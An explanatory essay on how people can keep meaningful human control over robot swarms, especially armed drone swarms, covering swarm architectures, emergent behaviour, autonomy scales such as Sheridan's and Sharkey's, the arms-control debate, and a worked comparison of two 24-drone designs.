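# Human control over robot swarms: levels of interaction and the legal and ethical thresholds

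## What a swarm is, and what human control over one would mean

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another towards a common goal, so that a person steers the group rather than each machine. The robots, or units, may be aircraft, boats, ground vehicles or a mixture. Engineers took the idea from ant colonies, bird flocks and schools of fish, in which animals respond to their neighbours and together achieve what none could alone. Civilian researchers want swarms for jobs such as searching disaster sites, while armed forces want them for reconnaissance, guarding perimeters and attacks that overwhelm air defences by sheer number. The operator watches and steers the swarm during a mission. The commander decides on the mission and its limits, and is accountable for both.

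Robots form a swarm by coordinating with one another, whatever their number. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) was the first survey of human-swarm interaction, the field that studies how people and swarms exchange orders and information. It describes each robot as following local control laws, which means that the robot computes its next move from its own state and from whatever is near it, including other robots. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found no agreed minimum size, with some experts accepting two units and others wanting at least forty.

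Many drones flying together may not be a swarm. Intel flew a then-record 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but an external computer commanded each one and the drones made no decisions of their own. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) suggests the word "proto-swarm" for an attack by many machines that do not coordinate with each other.

A robot team also differs from a swarm in that its members have explicit goals, make individual and group plans, and take on distinct roles. In CODE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, unmanned aircraft propose actions to a human supervisor, who approves them, rejects them or asks for more data. Journalists often call CODE a swarm project, but its manager disagrees. Some of the experts Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed found the distinction between teams and swarms unhelpful. It matters for control,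 though, because an operator can read a team's plan and object to it before the machines carry it out, while a swarm in the strict sense may have no group plan to read.

These cases are hard to tell apart by watching them in the air, because they differ in their algorithms. Anyone checking a product sold as a "swarm" should ask first how its units coordinate, then how many there are.

### Four ways to organise a swarm

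Verbruggen lists four arrangements, two with leaders and two without. Suppose twenty units are searching a valley, one detects a vehicle, and some unit has to go closer and look.

Under centralised control, a single lead unit receives the report and chooses which unit to send. This produces a good-enough answer quickly, and people can plan the swarm's behaviour in advance. But the lead unit carries a heavy computing load, its commands spread slowly, and an enemy who destroys it may cripple the whole swarm. Designers can reduce that last risk with a rule of succession, such as having the surviving unit with the lowest tail number take over, but this helps only if that unit has the equipment to lead.

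In a hierarchy, several squad leaders each direct their own units, perhaps under a higher leader. The swarm no longer depends on one machine, and it works better when communications are patchy. But orders are delayed because each one has to pass down through the layers, and the delay grows with the size of the group. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that hierarchies work best in small swarms.

A swarm that coordinates by consensus has no leader. The units vote, or hold an auction in which each one bids according to, say, its distance from the vehicle, and the best bid wins. Losing any one unit cannot stop the process, and adding units is easy. However, each unit bases its bid on local information, and people cannot easily see a consensus forming, so an operator may not know how far the swarm has got until it has finished.

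The last of the four arrangements is emergent coordination, in which each unit responds to what its neighbours do and the units need not exchange messages. Such a swarm can keep working when an enemy jams its radios, and it suits missions with a lot of uncertainty, but it is the hardest of the four to predict.

Many roboticists would not call the first arrangement a swarm, and some would exclude the second as well. Verbruggen includes both because political discussions do. Real designs also mix the four arrangements, so a single label for a whole swarm can mislead. For example, a swarm might share data by consensus but follow a leader along its route.

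More robust swarm designs are generally less predictable. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concluded this by ranking designs against each other on paper, not by testing them, but the reasoning is clear. A swarm that doesn't depend on one leader also has no single place where a person could see what it is about to do. A commander attacking an air-defence battery may care most about resilience and speed, while predictability may matter more against soft targets. Verbruggen adds that the cheap, simple units that make large swarms affordable also have poorer sensors, radios and processors. The features that attract armed forces to swarms are therefore largely the same ones that make control difficult.

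### Emergent behaviour: Couzin's model

Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interactions among units, without anyone having programmed it into any single unit. The biologist Iain Couzin and colleagues built a well-known model of it to explain how animals move in groups, and Kolling and colleagues use that model to introduce swarm algorithms.

Each individual in the model has three concentric zones around it, and the model's settings are their radii. If a neighbour enters the innermost zone, the individual turns away to avoid a collision. Otherwise, it turns to match the heading of neighbours in the middle zone and moves towards those in the outer one. Each individual then takes a step and repeats the calculation.

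These rules produce four kinds of group movement. When the middle zone is very narrow, the group mills about in a loose cluster. When the zone is wider, the individuals circle an empty centre in a ring. As it widens further, they travel together in roughly the same direction, and then in close alignment. The ring is a property of the group alone, since no individual has an instruction to form one or any way to measure whether one exists.

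A small change in a rule about one unit and its neighbours can change what the whole group does. The outcome also depends on how the individuals are positioned and moving at the start, not just on the radii, so an operator who knows every line of the program may still not know which of the four movements will appear.

Testing single units is therefore not enough. Verbruggen points out that verifying that each unit follows its rules does not verify the behaviour of the collective. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for deriving group behaviour from individual rules, or the rules from the behaviour. Some researchers warn that people may struggle even to abort an emergent swarm's mission if the swarm starts to act dangerously.

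The range of things a swarm can do is limited. Couzin's model produces only four kinds of movement, and researchers can run it many times to map which settings lead to which. Verbruggen, who is otherwise pessimistic, does not regard verification as impossible in principle. Outdoor swarms are harder to verify because their signals are delayed, their units' programs include deliberate randomness, and no laboratory reproduces their environment.

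### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from criticism of British policy. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and that this could be lawful. Meanwhile, ministers assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control.

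In April 2013, Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on the review of new weapons, argued that "human control" on its own rules out nothing, because somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. Under this standard, the people responsible must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's likely effects, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

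Diplomats soon took up the phrase. In 2014 states began to discuss autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Many delegations welcomed the new term but often didn't specify what humans should control. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the UN institute UNIDIR, noted that some speakers now meant control over the weapon and others meant control over its critical functions, such as selecting targets, while Article 36 had meant control over the attack.

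An older vocabulary describes a person's place in relation to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon needs a person's approval before it attacks. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. These terms are useful, but they don't describe what the person knows or has time to consider. An operator who approves forty targets in a minute is in the loop, yet cannot have judged any of them. UNIDIR preferred Article 36's term partly because it draws attention to the quality of control.

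People still use "meaningful human control" as another name for the loop. Verbruggen found that use in the literature, along with three others. Some scholars use the phrase for the stages of targeting at which people can intervene, others for a legal device that keeps humans responsible for the outcome, and others for a design principle that preserves moral responsibility. An arrangement can fit one of these uses but not another. For example, a commander might accept full legal responsibility for a swarm that nobody can recall after launch, which would satisfy someone concerned with liability but not someone concerned with intervention.

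Governments disagree about the term as well. Russia objected that it politicised the talks, and the United States called it divisive. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft from the group of government experts that now conducts the talks, uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Campaigners seem less concerned about the wording. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two phrases as alternatives and puts the substance before the name. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more specific about that substance. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) names realistic testing and adequately predictable, reliable targeting functions as essential to making control meaningful. On that view, part of human control takes place long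 before an operator uses the system.

No treaty is about to define human control. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a CCW review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. For now, a workable definition of human control is enough human involvement for people to determine, and answer for, what a system does, though there is disagreement about how much is enough.

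### Why one operator and one weapon is the wrong picture

Most of this debate has pictured a person with one weapon, or at most a few. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give two reasons why a swarm does not fit this picture. First, an operator cannot directly control every unit, and even trying to would be counterproductive, so human control has to shift to the group. Second, the units interact with each other as well as with the operator, so some of the swarm's behavior results from exchanges that involve no person. The chair of the 2016 CCW talks had already said it was unclear how people could keep meaningful control over force when swarms multiply it.

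Article 36's insistence on control over individual attacks adds to the difficulty, because twenty units striking twenty vehicles could count as one attack or twenty. The 2025 draft does little to settle this. It defines an autonomous weapon as a system with "one or more weapons", so a whole swarm could count as one system, but one system can still make many attacks. Article 36 allowed that a single attack may include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful once a system makes multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, its context and the expected effects. A single human decision to strike twenty tanks in an empty desert might pass that test, but a decision to strike twenty vehicles scattered through a town probably would not, since a bus may be passing one of them and not the others.

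Ekelhof and Persi Paoli deny that swarms are inevitably beyond human control, and nothing in how swarms are engineered contradicts them. But a commander can control the group without controlling each strike.

Human control over swarms is already a practical problem. Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be decades away, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that none yet existed. But *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack two years earlier near Bakhmut, Ukraine, in which ten drones killed at least two combatants after AI had identified the targets. Whether the drones were a swarm or a proto-swarm depends on whether they coordinated with one another.

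Assessing human control over a swarm means asking whether the people who launch and steer it know enough, and can do enough in time, to determine what it does and to answer for it. The assessment best starts with a list of the mission's decisions and whether a person or a machine makes each one, which scales of autonomy are designed to show. The next steps are to examine how orders reach the units, and then whether a real operator can follow the swarm and act before it is too late, including when the division of work changes mid-mission. Legal duties and moral responsibility come after these because both depend on what people could know and do. A commander can use the answers to set limits on the swarm before launch, have engineers test that the limits hold, and compare the result with swarms that have already flown. The arrangement can be judged against a threshold, meaning a condition for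 being lawful or ethically acceptable, only after these steps.

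## Listing who decides what: levels of autonomy in a swarm

Engineers have used numbered scales since the 1970s to describe how people and machines divide work. The best known, by the American engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to anyone. The levels in between differ mainly in who makes the final decision. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and then reports what it did. Kolling and colleagues place human-swarm systems at level 7 or above.

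If that rating applied to a swarm's attacks, people would learn of them only afterwards. But Kolling and colleagues were rating swarms in general, and they note that much of a swarm's autonomy serves to coordinate its units. Drones that adjust their course and spacing without human approval will score high on Sheridan's scale even if a person makes every decision to shoot.

Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, use a shorter scale that Mi and Yang devised for swarms of unmanned vehicles. It has four levels:

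- In manual operation, a person makes all the decisions and performs the swarm's actions.
- In human-oriented semi-autonomy, the swarm often relies on human instructions.
- In machine-oriented semi-autonomy, the swarm mostly runs itself and tells the person about important events.
- In full autonomy, the swarm performs its task without human intervention.

In *A review of human swarm interaction*, Barca (2026) still uses the scale unchanged and does not expect fully autonomous swarms to work in unstructured, changing environments soon. However, the scale measures only how much a swarm depends on people, not what it depends on them for, so a swarm that needed help with every obstacle but attacked on its own initiative could count as human-oriented.

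Other researchers classify the person's job instead. Hussein and Abbass use five roles from Jean Scholtz, who studied how people work with robots. A supervisor judges the situation against the mission's objectives and can change the overall plan. An operator, in Scholtz's sense, controls low-level actions such as a robot's movements. A teammate works alongside the robots and gives them high-level commands without changing the goal. A mechanic repairs or adjusts the robots. A bystander gives no commands, though a robot may swerve to avoid hitting them.

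The person who watches and steers a swarm will mostly be a supervisor or teammate in Scholtz's terms, rather than an "operator", whose job is narrower. This is probably preferable, since Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms did better than swarms whose low-level actions people controlled, although people adapted better to unstructured surroundings. One person may move between roles during a mission, for example from teammate to supervisor when the plan has to change.

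Bystanders matter a great deal when a swarm is armed, because they include civilians in the search area. Hussein and Abbass set them aside as less relevant to their subject, and scales that divide decisions between operator and machine leave them out.

### What a swarm can do and what it may do

Hussein and Abbass distinguish automation, which is what a swarm can do without help, from autonomy, which is the freedom people give it to decide for itself. One way to measure automation is by how much the swarm depends on people for a given task. Researchers often fail to separate the two. Kolling and colleagues, for instance, call Sheridan's ten points "levels of automation", although the points mostly describe freedom to decide.

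If a swarm has more autonomy than its automation supports, people rely on it for things it does badly. Suppose its software recognises military trucks reliably in open desert but confuses them with timber lorries under trees. Letting the swarm choose targets in a forest would then give it too much autonomy, even if the same permission had caused no errors in the desert. If the swarm has less autonomy than its automation supports, the operator has to do work that the machines could have done. Hussein and Abbass add that people may reject automation that has more autonomy than they trust it with.

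How well the mission goes isn't a sufficient basis for setting the autonomy of an armed swarm. A commander may have good reason to keep the decision to attack in human hands, even if the software identifies vehicles more accurately than the operator does, because somebody has to answer for the attack. Giving a swarm less autonomy than it could use can therefore be justified, even though it makes the mission less effective.

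The distinction also helps readers interpret manufacturers' claims. A demonstration that a swarm can find and hit a target is evidence about automation under the conditions tested. The commander still decides how much freedom the swarm should have.

### Sharkey's line for weapons

The scales of Sheridan and of Mi and Yang describe arrangements without judging them. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sorts human supervision of weapons into five levels and separates the acceptable ones from the unacceptable. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, wrote it as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts unconnected with the Red Cross.

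| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
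| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws the line for acceptable human control before level 3, so a weapon can fail even with a human in the loop. Many people would expect the line to fall between levels 3 and 4, where the weapon stops needing permission.

The reasons are psychological. People reason in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, and is easily disrupted by stress or haste. When people reason automatically, they settle on a coherent story and overlook missing information. In Sharkey's examples, people loading muck rakes onto a truck seem to be loading rifles, and a man firing a gun seems hostile until somebody looks around and notices the wolf that is after his goats. People reasoning automatically also tend to accept suggestions, which psychologists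 call automation bias when the suggestions come from a computer.

Sharkey's evidence against level 3 is an experiment by Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems. She tested an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate.

Level 4 adds time pressure. The attack also goes ahead unless somebody objects, which Sharkey thinks undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. His example of what hurried vetoes lead to is the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

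The missile supervision experiment is good evidence that people can approve a computer's proposal without properly weighing it, but a single experiment cannot show that nobody could weigh one properly. Sharkey also concedes that the same bias can affect level 2, since people given a ranked list tend to pick the first item. An operator with ten seconds to choose from a list may well judge worse than one with ten minutes and good pictures to consider a single proposal.

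Sharkey's own conditions for meaningful control explain why. The commander or operator must:

- know the target area and its context fully at the time of the specific attack;
- be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned;
- take an active mental part in the attack;
- have time to think about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it might do;
- be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

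Whether control is adequate depends more on these conditions than on the level number, which is a rough guide to whether an arrangement is likely to meet them. The conditions are harder to meet for a swarm, because it may present a dozen vehicles at once and the operator needs enough time and information for each one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's levels, with slight changes, but let the required level vary with the weapon's use. They propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part states what kind of shared control the law should require. One rule might require only that a person be able to veto attacks when a swarm defends a ship on the open sea against incoming missiles, while another might require a person to choose every target when the swarm hunts vehicles near a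 town.

This seems more realistic than a single threshold for all weapons, though someone has to write the rules and settle borderline cases. Swarms will produce many such cases, since one search area can include both empty fields and a village.

### Five patterns of human control

Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) start from what the person in charge has to know and describe five patterns of control in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*.

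In real-time control, an operator follows the current situation and the robot carries out each instruction at once, as when a soldier flies a small reconnaissance drone. The operator needs situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. This includes the ethical and legal aspects.

Distributed real-time control divides this work among a team. A pilot and a sensor operator fly the Reaper, a large armed drone, usually with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. No single member needs to understand the whole situation, but the team together must, so their control depends on how well they communicate.

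In prior control, people give the robot precise instructions before the mission, and it carries them out hours or even days later. Militaries may want this when radio links are unreliable, a signal would give the robot away, events move too fast for people, or there are too many robots to steer. The person giving the instructions has to imagine what the robot might meet, which the researchers call anticipatory awareness.

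Their example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles for up to two hours looking for a radar with a particular signature and then attacks it. The time limit helps the user keep control, because the user has to predict only two hours ahead. They also imagine a drone that photographs a village along a route chosen to avoid its sacred buildings. If it flies over a funeral procession that nobody foresaw, the person who planned the route may have lost meaningful control.

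Goal-based control also happens in advance, but the person specifies a result and lets the robot choose its actions. The person must understand how the system turns goals into actions, as well as anticipate what it will encounter. The researchers discuss *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 campaign film in which tiny drones hunt people using pictures of their faces. An operator would have to know what the drones do when faces look alike, when a face is partly hidden or when the target stands in a crowd. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone could know this, so they reject the weapon as insufficiently controllable.

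In human-machine teaming, people and robots would coordinate when they need to and work separately when they can. In one example, two robot dogs scout ahead of two soldiers during a house search. Teaming depends on justified trust, which builds slowly, and the researchers judged that machines were not yet capable of teaming.

van Diggelen and colleagues do not rank the patterns from good to bad. They describe control along three dimensions: what people control, when they do so and who does it. Each has three options, which makes 27 possible combinations, and the five patterns are the ones most relevant to the debate over military systems. None is inherently better than the others. But the later patterns are harder to design and test, and they make it harder to say who is responsible, so a designer needs a compelling reason to use them.

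The researchers treat a swarm as the robot in real-time control as long as people can think of it as a single system. A swarm whose lead unit passes on orders meets this demanding condition fairly well. In a swarm with emergent coordination, though, even a real-time instruction may work more like a goal than an action, and the operator would then need the same understanding of the system that goal-based control requires.

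### The case against a single level

Kolling and colleagues report that Cummings raised a more basic problem in 2004 by separating the autonomy within a swarm from the autonomy involved in the operator's decisions. Units may choose their formation entirely by themselves while a person makes every important decision, and a single number for the whole system's autonomy doesn't show this difference.

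Verbruggen uses the same distinction to argue that levels of autonomy suit swarms badly. A swarm has one relationship with the people who direct it and another with its own units. Even when people choose the targets, the units may have some freedom in how they carry out the attack. She also warns against judging swarms by the standards for munitions. A swarm can do far more after launch than a missile, and its units respond to one another, so she thinks people also need some control after launch.

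Designers can give each function its own level of autonomy. Verbruggen lists a version of this among the ways to keep weapons under human control. In her version, designers identify every step in finding and attacking a target and assign each to a person or a machine.

Kolling and colleagues also built swarm controls with an "autonomy spectrum", which lets users select a separate level of autonomy for each control task and switch between combinations of levels along set routes. Users improved the swarm's performance somewhat in a patrol-and-pursuit scenario, though the designers concluded that much work remained. The trial suggests that separate levels are practical, but it did not test whether they preserve human control over force.

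*Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms* (Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich, 2026), a German paper, casts doubt on the idea, at least for some swarms. It applies the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" to individual functions. A person is in the loop for any function that cannot proceed without their decision and on the loop for those they only supervise. They can supervise in real time, at intervals, after actions, or beforehand by setting limits.

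The paper concludes that keeping a human in the loop is "virtually impossible" when units make decisions among themselves, and that real-time supervision suits such swarms poorly. Humans would then be able only to set limits in advance and review the swarm's actions afterwards. If so, dividing functions one by one between humans and machines would achieve little in a decentralised swarm, because the machines would end up with nearly all of them.

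This conclusion goes too far, even by the paper's own definition. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe an operator who chooses a target and authorises the swarm to attack it. The units then decide which of them will attack, using criteria such as distance and payload. A person can therefore be in the loop for an attack by a decentralised swarm, provided that orders and information get through, even though no one can be in the loop for every adjustment between units. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also base their comparison on qualitative ratings drawn from other studies, not on an experiment of their own.

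### Command, control and coordination

Assigning functions requires a list of them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli offer a starting point by dividing human involvement in a swarm into three parts. Command is the orders people give. Control, in their narrow sense, is how the swarm distributes tasks, for example through one lead unit or several squad leaders. Coordination is how the units carry out those tasks together.

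The division helps show who decides what, which a single level of autonomy would hide. When the US Air Force tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, officials asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths as they flew, so the planners had to think in terms of "a box" that the drones would stay inside. In Ekelhof and Persi Paoli's terms, people set the box through command, while the drones chose their paths through coordination.

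But the three parts sort decisions by who exchanges instructions with whom, not by how serious the consequences could be. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli list target identification alongside formation, spacing, flight paths and task distribution as matters for which a swarm needs algorithms. An identification error may kill a family in a car, which is far more serious than losing the two drones that a spacing error might destroy.

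The boundaries between the three parts also depend on the swarm's design. Choosing a route is command if the operator does it and coordination if the units do. When drones carry different warheads, choosing which one attacks affects the size of the explosion and the danger to nearby homes, even though the choice looks like coordination. Anyone using the three parts therefore also has to ask whether each decision could change who or what gets hit.

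### An example: 24 drones searching for vehicles

As an example, 24 drones have 30 minutes to search a 2 km by 3 km rectangle of land for military vehicles. The area divides into 24 squares, 500 m on a side, one per drone. Every drone carries a camera and a small explosive charge. The commander sets the area, the time limit and the kinds of vehicle that count as targets, and one operator watches and steers the drones.

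Two companies offer swarms for the job. The table lists seven functions and who decides each one during the mission.

| Function | What someone or something must decide | Swarm A | Swarm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Which route each drone flies | Drones | Operator |
| Spacing | How far apart the drones stay | Drones | Drones |
| Task sharing | Which drone searches which square | Drones | Operator |
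| Detection | Whether an object is a vehicle of the kind sought | Drones | Drones |
| Target selection | Which detected vehicle to attack | Operator | Drones |
| Attack | Whether and when to strike it | Operator | Drones |
| Abort | Whether to call off a strike or the mission | Operator | Operator |

In both swarms, the drones decide four functions and the operator decides three. A scale that only counted functions would give both swarms the same overall level, and on Mi and Yang's scale both are semi-autonomous. Swarm B might even appear to be under closer human control, because its operator is busy assigning squares and drawing 24 routes.

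Yet people have much less control over the use of force in swarm B. In swarm A, a drone strikes only after a person has chosen the target vehicle and ordered the attack. In swarm B, the drones choose targets and strike, and the operator can only call them off. If swarm A marks vehicles on a map and lets the operator pick among them, it is at Sharkey's level 2. Swarm B is at level 5, or at level 4 if it pauses before each strike to allow a veto. Sharkey would therefore reject swarm B, but could accept swarm A if its operator had the time and information to deliberate.

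Counting individual decisions would be even more misleading. If each drone in swarm A adjusts its spacing once a second, the swarm makes 43,200 adjustments in half an hour. Suppose the operator orders five strikes in that time. The machines have then made more than 99.9 per cent of the decisions, even though the operator has made every decision to use force. A swarm can therefore rank near the top of Sheridan's scale while a human still decides when to attack.

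The patterns of van Diggelen and colleagues also apply to each function separately. In swarm A, the search is goal-based and the attack is under real-time control. In swarm B, the operator directs the flying in real time, while the attacks follow from the target description the commander gave before launch. The commander needs to have anticipated every vehicle the drones could confuse with a military one, including the farmer's old army truck.

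The table leaves out what happens when nobody responds. If the radio link fails, swarm A cannot receive an order to attack, so it makes no new strikes. Swarm B keeps attacking unless its designers have programmed it to stop, and the operator can no longer abort the attack. Each row should therefore record what the swarm does by default as well as who decides.

The rows also depend on one another. In swarm A the drones detect the vehicles, so the operator chooses only among those the software has marked. The drones also divide the search among themselves, which affects how many views of each vehicle the operator gets and from what angles. If the software mistakes a tractor and trailer for a rocket launcher and sends one blurred picture, the operator may approve the strike without judging anything. Kolling and colleagues cite a related point from Cummings, that autonomy in coordination indirectly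 affects the operator's situation awareness. Each "operator" entry should include a note of what that person will see and how long they will have.

Emergent behaviour is harder to deal with, because this kind of table rests on the assumption that a person or machine decides each important outcome. If every drone has a rule to move towards any neighbour that has found a vehicle, a dozen drones might gather over one farm and leave most of the area unsearched. No row of the table covers that outcome. In swarm B, several drones might then strike the same truck when the commander had expected a single small explosion.

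Designers who saw this in a simulation could add a row for how many drones may strike one vehicle and give that decision to the operator, but they cannot do the same for behaviour they have never seen. Verbruggen's objection therefore still largely holds for emergent swarms, even when each function has its own level of autonomy. It applies less to a swarm with a lead unit, because designers can trace most group behaviour to an instruction and enter it in the table before launch.

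## Choosing how people give a swarm orders

An order to a single drone can name an action, but an order to a swarm has to work through the rules by which its units respond to one another. Kolling and colleagues identify four ways to give such an order. The operator can switch the swarm to a different behaviour, change the settings of its current behaviour, alter the surroundings that the units sense, or steer a few units that the rest follow. To compare these methods, suppose the operator of the 24 drones in the last example wants a closer look at a wood in the north-east corner of the search area.

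### From order to group behaviour

With behaviour selection, the operator picks a behaviour from a library, such as "gather at this point", and orders some or all of the drones to perform it. Each drone then switches from its current control program to the one for that behaviour. The operator decides when to send the order and usually which drones receive it, while the drones work out their own routes and spacing. The order is short, so it puts little load on the radio link.

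If the operator picks the wrong behaviour, nothing looks broken, because every drone is following its program. A behaviour can also fail where its designers' assumptions don't hold. One gathering algorithm has a mathematical proof that the robots will meet, but the proof assumes there are no obstacles. Choosing well also takes practice. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people chose whether a simulated swarm should disperse or gather to cover as much ground as possible among obstacles. They chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent after 50 trials.

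The operator can instead change a parameter, which alters only a number in the drones' rules. Reducing the distance between drones from 500 m to 100 m, for example, would draw the swarm together without any order about the wood. The result comes from the drones' interactions and can be surprising. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) gives the example of two drones hovering 100 m apart that are ordered to stay 50 m apart. They approach at 10 m/s each and start braking when the gap reaches 50 m. A drone flying at speed *v* and braking at rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop, so at 10 m/s² each one overshoots by 5 m and the gap shrinks to 40 m. They back away, overshoot again, and keep swinging between 40 m and 60 m. An operator might halve the acceleration to reduce the swing, but the drones would then swing between 30 m and 70 m.

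Software can easily correct this for two drones, but not for dozens that all push and pull on each other. In simulations with 37 drones, Saffre and colleagues found that high acceleration and low speed produced a regular grid, while low acceleration and high speed sent the drones into complicated orbits around the centre. Some designs leave even more to the drones. In one that Kolling and colleagues describe, the operator could mark parts of a map as likely or unlikely to contain targets, but these marks served more as advice than as orders, because each drone had a "conformity" setting that determined whether it followed them.

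The operator can also change what the drones sense. A virtual beacon over the wood would make every drone within range adopt a particular behaviour, such as slowing down and circling. Other designs use virtual pheromones, which are signals that fade with time, like the scent trails of ants. In Saffre and colleagues' version, all the drones share a digital map on which a signal builds up wherever none of them has been recently. Drones head for strong signals and clear them by visiting. The operator can "paint" new areas onto the map, erase others, or add a large amount of signal over the wood to attract drones to it.

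With this method, the operator chooses the place but not which drones will respond or how many. The operator doesn't need to know where the drones are, which is a practical advantage. But the order stays in force until somebody removes it or it fades, so a forgotten beacon can keep diverting drones that are only passing through.

Finally, the operator can fly one drone to the wood and let the others follow. The leader's neighbours respond to its movement, and their neighbours respond to them. In some designs the neighbours recognise the leader and copy its heading. In others the leader looks like any other unit and only shifts the average that its neighbours follow. Kolling and colleagues report that people had better control when the units could recognise the leader, although unrecognised leaders did better when the units' sensors made large errors. The typical failure is that part of the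 swarm stays behind. Saffre and colleagues saw isolated clusters form. When they made every drone respond to the leader as well as to its own two nearest neighbours, clusters still formed but dissolved after a while.

These differences matter most when an order can lead to an attack. If the operator marks one truck and selects "strike", the order specifies the target. An "attack here" beacon would specify only an area, leaving open how many drones strike and what they hit. The effect of changing a parameter can be even harder to see. For example, each drone might be allowed to strike once its software is 95 per cent sure that it sees a military vehicle. Lowering that threshold to 80 per cent would change who gets killed, even though nobody has named a target and the control might look the same as the one for spacing.

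### How the operator's effort grows

Computer scientists have a notation for how an algorithm's running time grows with the size of the problem. Kolling and colleagues use it to describe how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, *n*.

- Effort is O(1) if it stays constant. Drawing a search area on a map takes one action whether ten drones or a thousand respond, provided that they avoid each other without help.
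- Effort is O(*n*) if each robot needs its own share of attention, as when robots search separate areas independently.
- Effort is O(>*n*) if it grows faster than the number of robots. This happens when robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate by themselves, as when an operator has to make several of them push one box.

Swarms are attractive largely because of the prospect of O(1) control, which is possible only while the operator can treat the swarm as a single unit. If half the drones should watch the wood while the rest search the fields, the operator has to direct two groups. With *k* groups that each need separate orders, the effort is at least *k* times that of one group, or O(*k*). If every drone needs its own orders, control is back to O(*n*).

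If each group needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention and can then be left alone for 100 seconds, one person can look after six groups, provided the groups don't get in each other's way. If the operator has to keep every pair of groups apart by hand, the effort grows much faster than the number of groups, because six groups form 15 pairs and twelve form 66.

Kolling and colleagues found that studies with complex missions commonly split the swarm into subgroups, and they expect most operators to have to manage them. They conjecture that subgroups steered by leaders will interfere with one another less but need attention more often, while those controlled by behaviour selection will interfere more but need attention less often. Beacons divide the swarm without anyone selecting robots, so the operator's effort depends more on the size and complexity of the area than on the number of robots.

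The notation describes only growth, so a single O(1) order can still be very hard to get right if the operator cannot predict how the swarm will respond.

It also shows where swarming does not help. Kolling and colleagues count authorising weapon releases one after another as O(*n*) work. If a person must choose each target, this work grows with the number of targets rather than drones. If the operator of the 24 drones takes two minutes over each vehicle, five vehicles take ten minutes of a 30-minute mission, but fifty would take an hour and forty minutes. The operator could instead order the swarm to attack every military vehicle in the rectangle. That is O(1) again, but only because nobody would then consider each attack in the way Article 36 asked.

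### Human operators against autonomous swarms

*Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) reported the first experiment to compare behaviour selection with beacons. Each of the 32 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, used one of the two methods. Both methods offered the same seven behaviours, such as stopping, moving to a point, spreading out and wandering at random. After 25 minutes of training, the participants steered simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots through seven five-minute missions. They earned points when the robots found objects that appeared at random and stayed close enough to collect information from them. An object lost value while no robot was collecting from it. The robots also had to keep an unbroken chain of radio links to a base.

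With 100 robots, people who used behaviour selection scored 779 points on average, and people who used beacons scored 627. Part of the reason seems to be that a beacon instruction changed the behaviour of about 30 robots, while a selection instruction changed the behaviour of about 10. Beacon users who affected more robots at a time tended to score lower.

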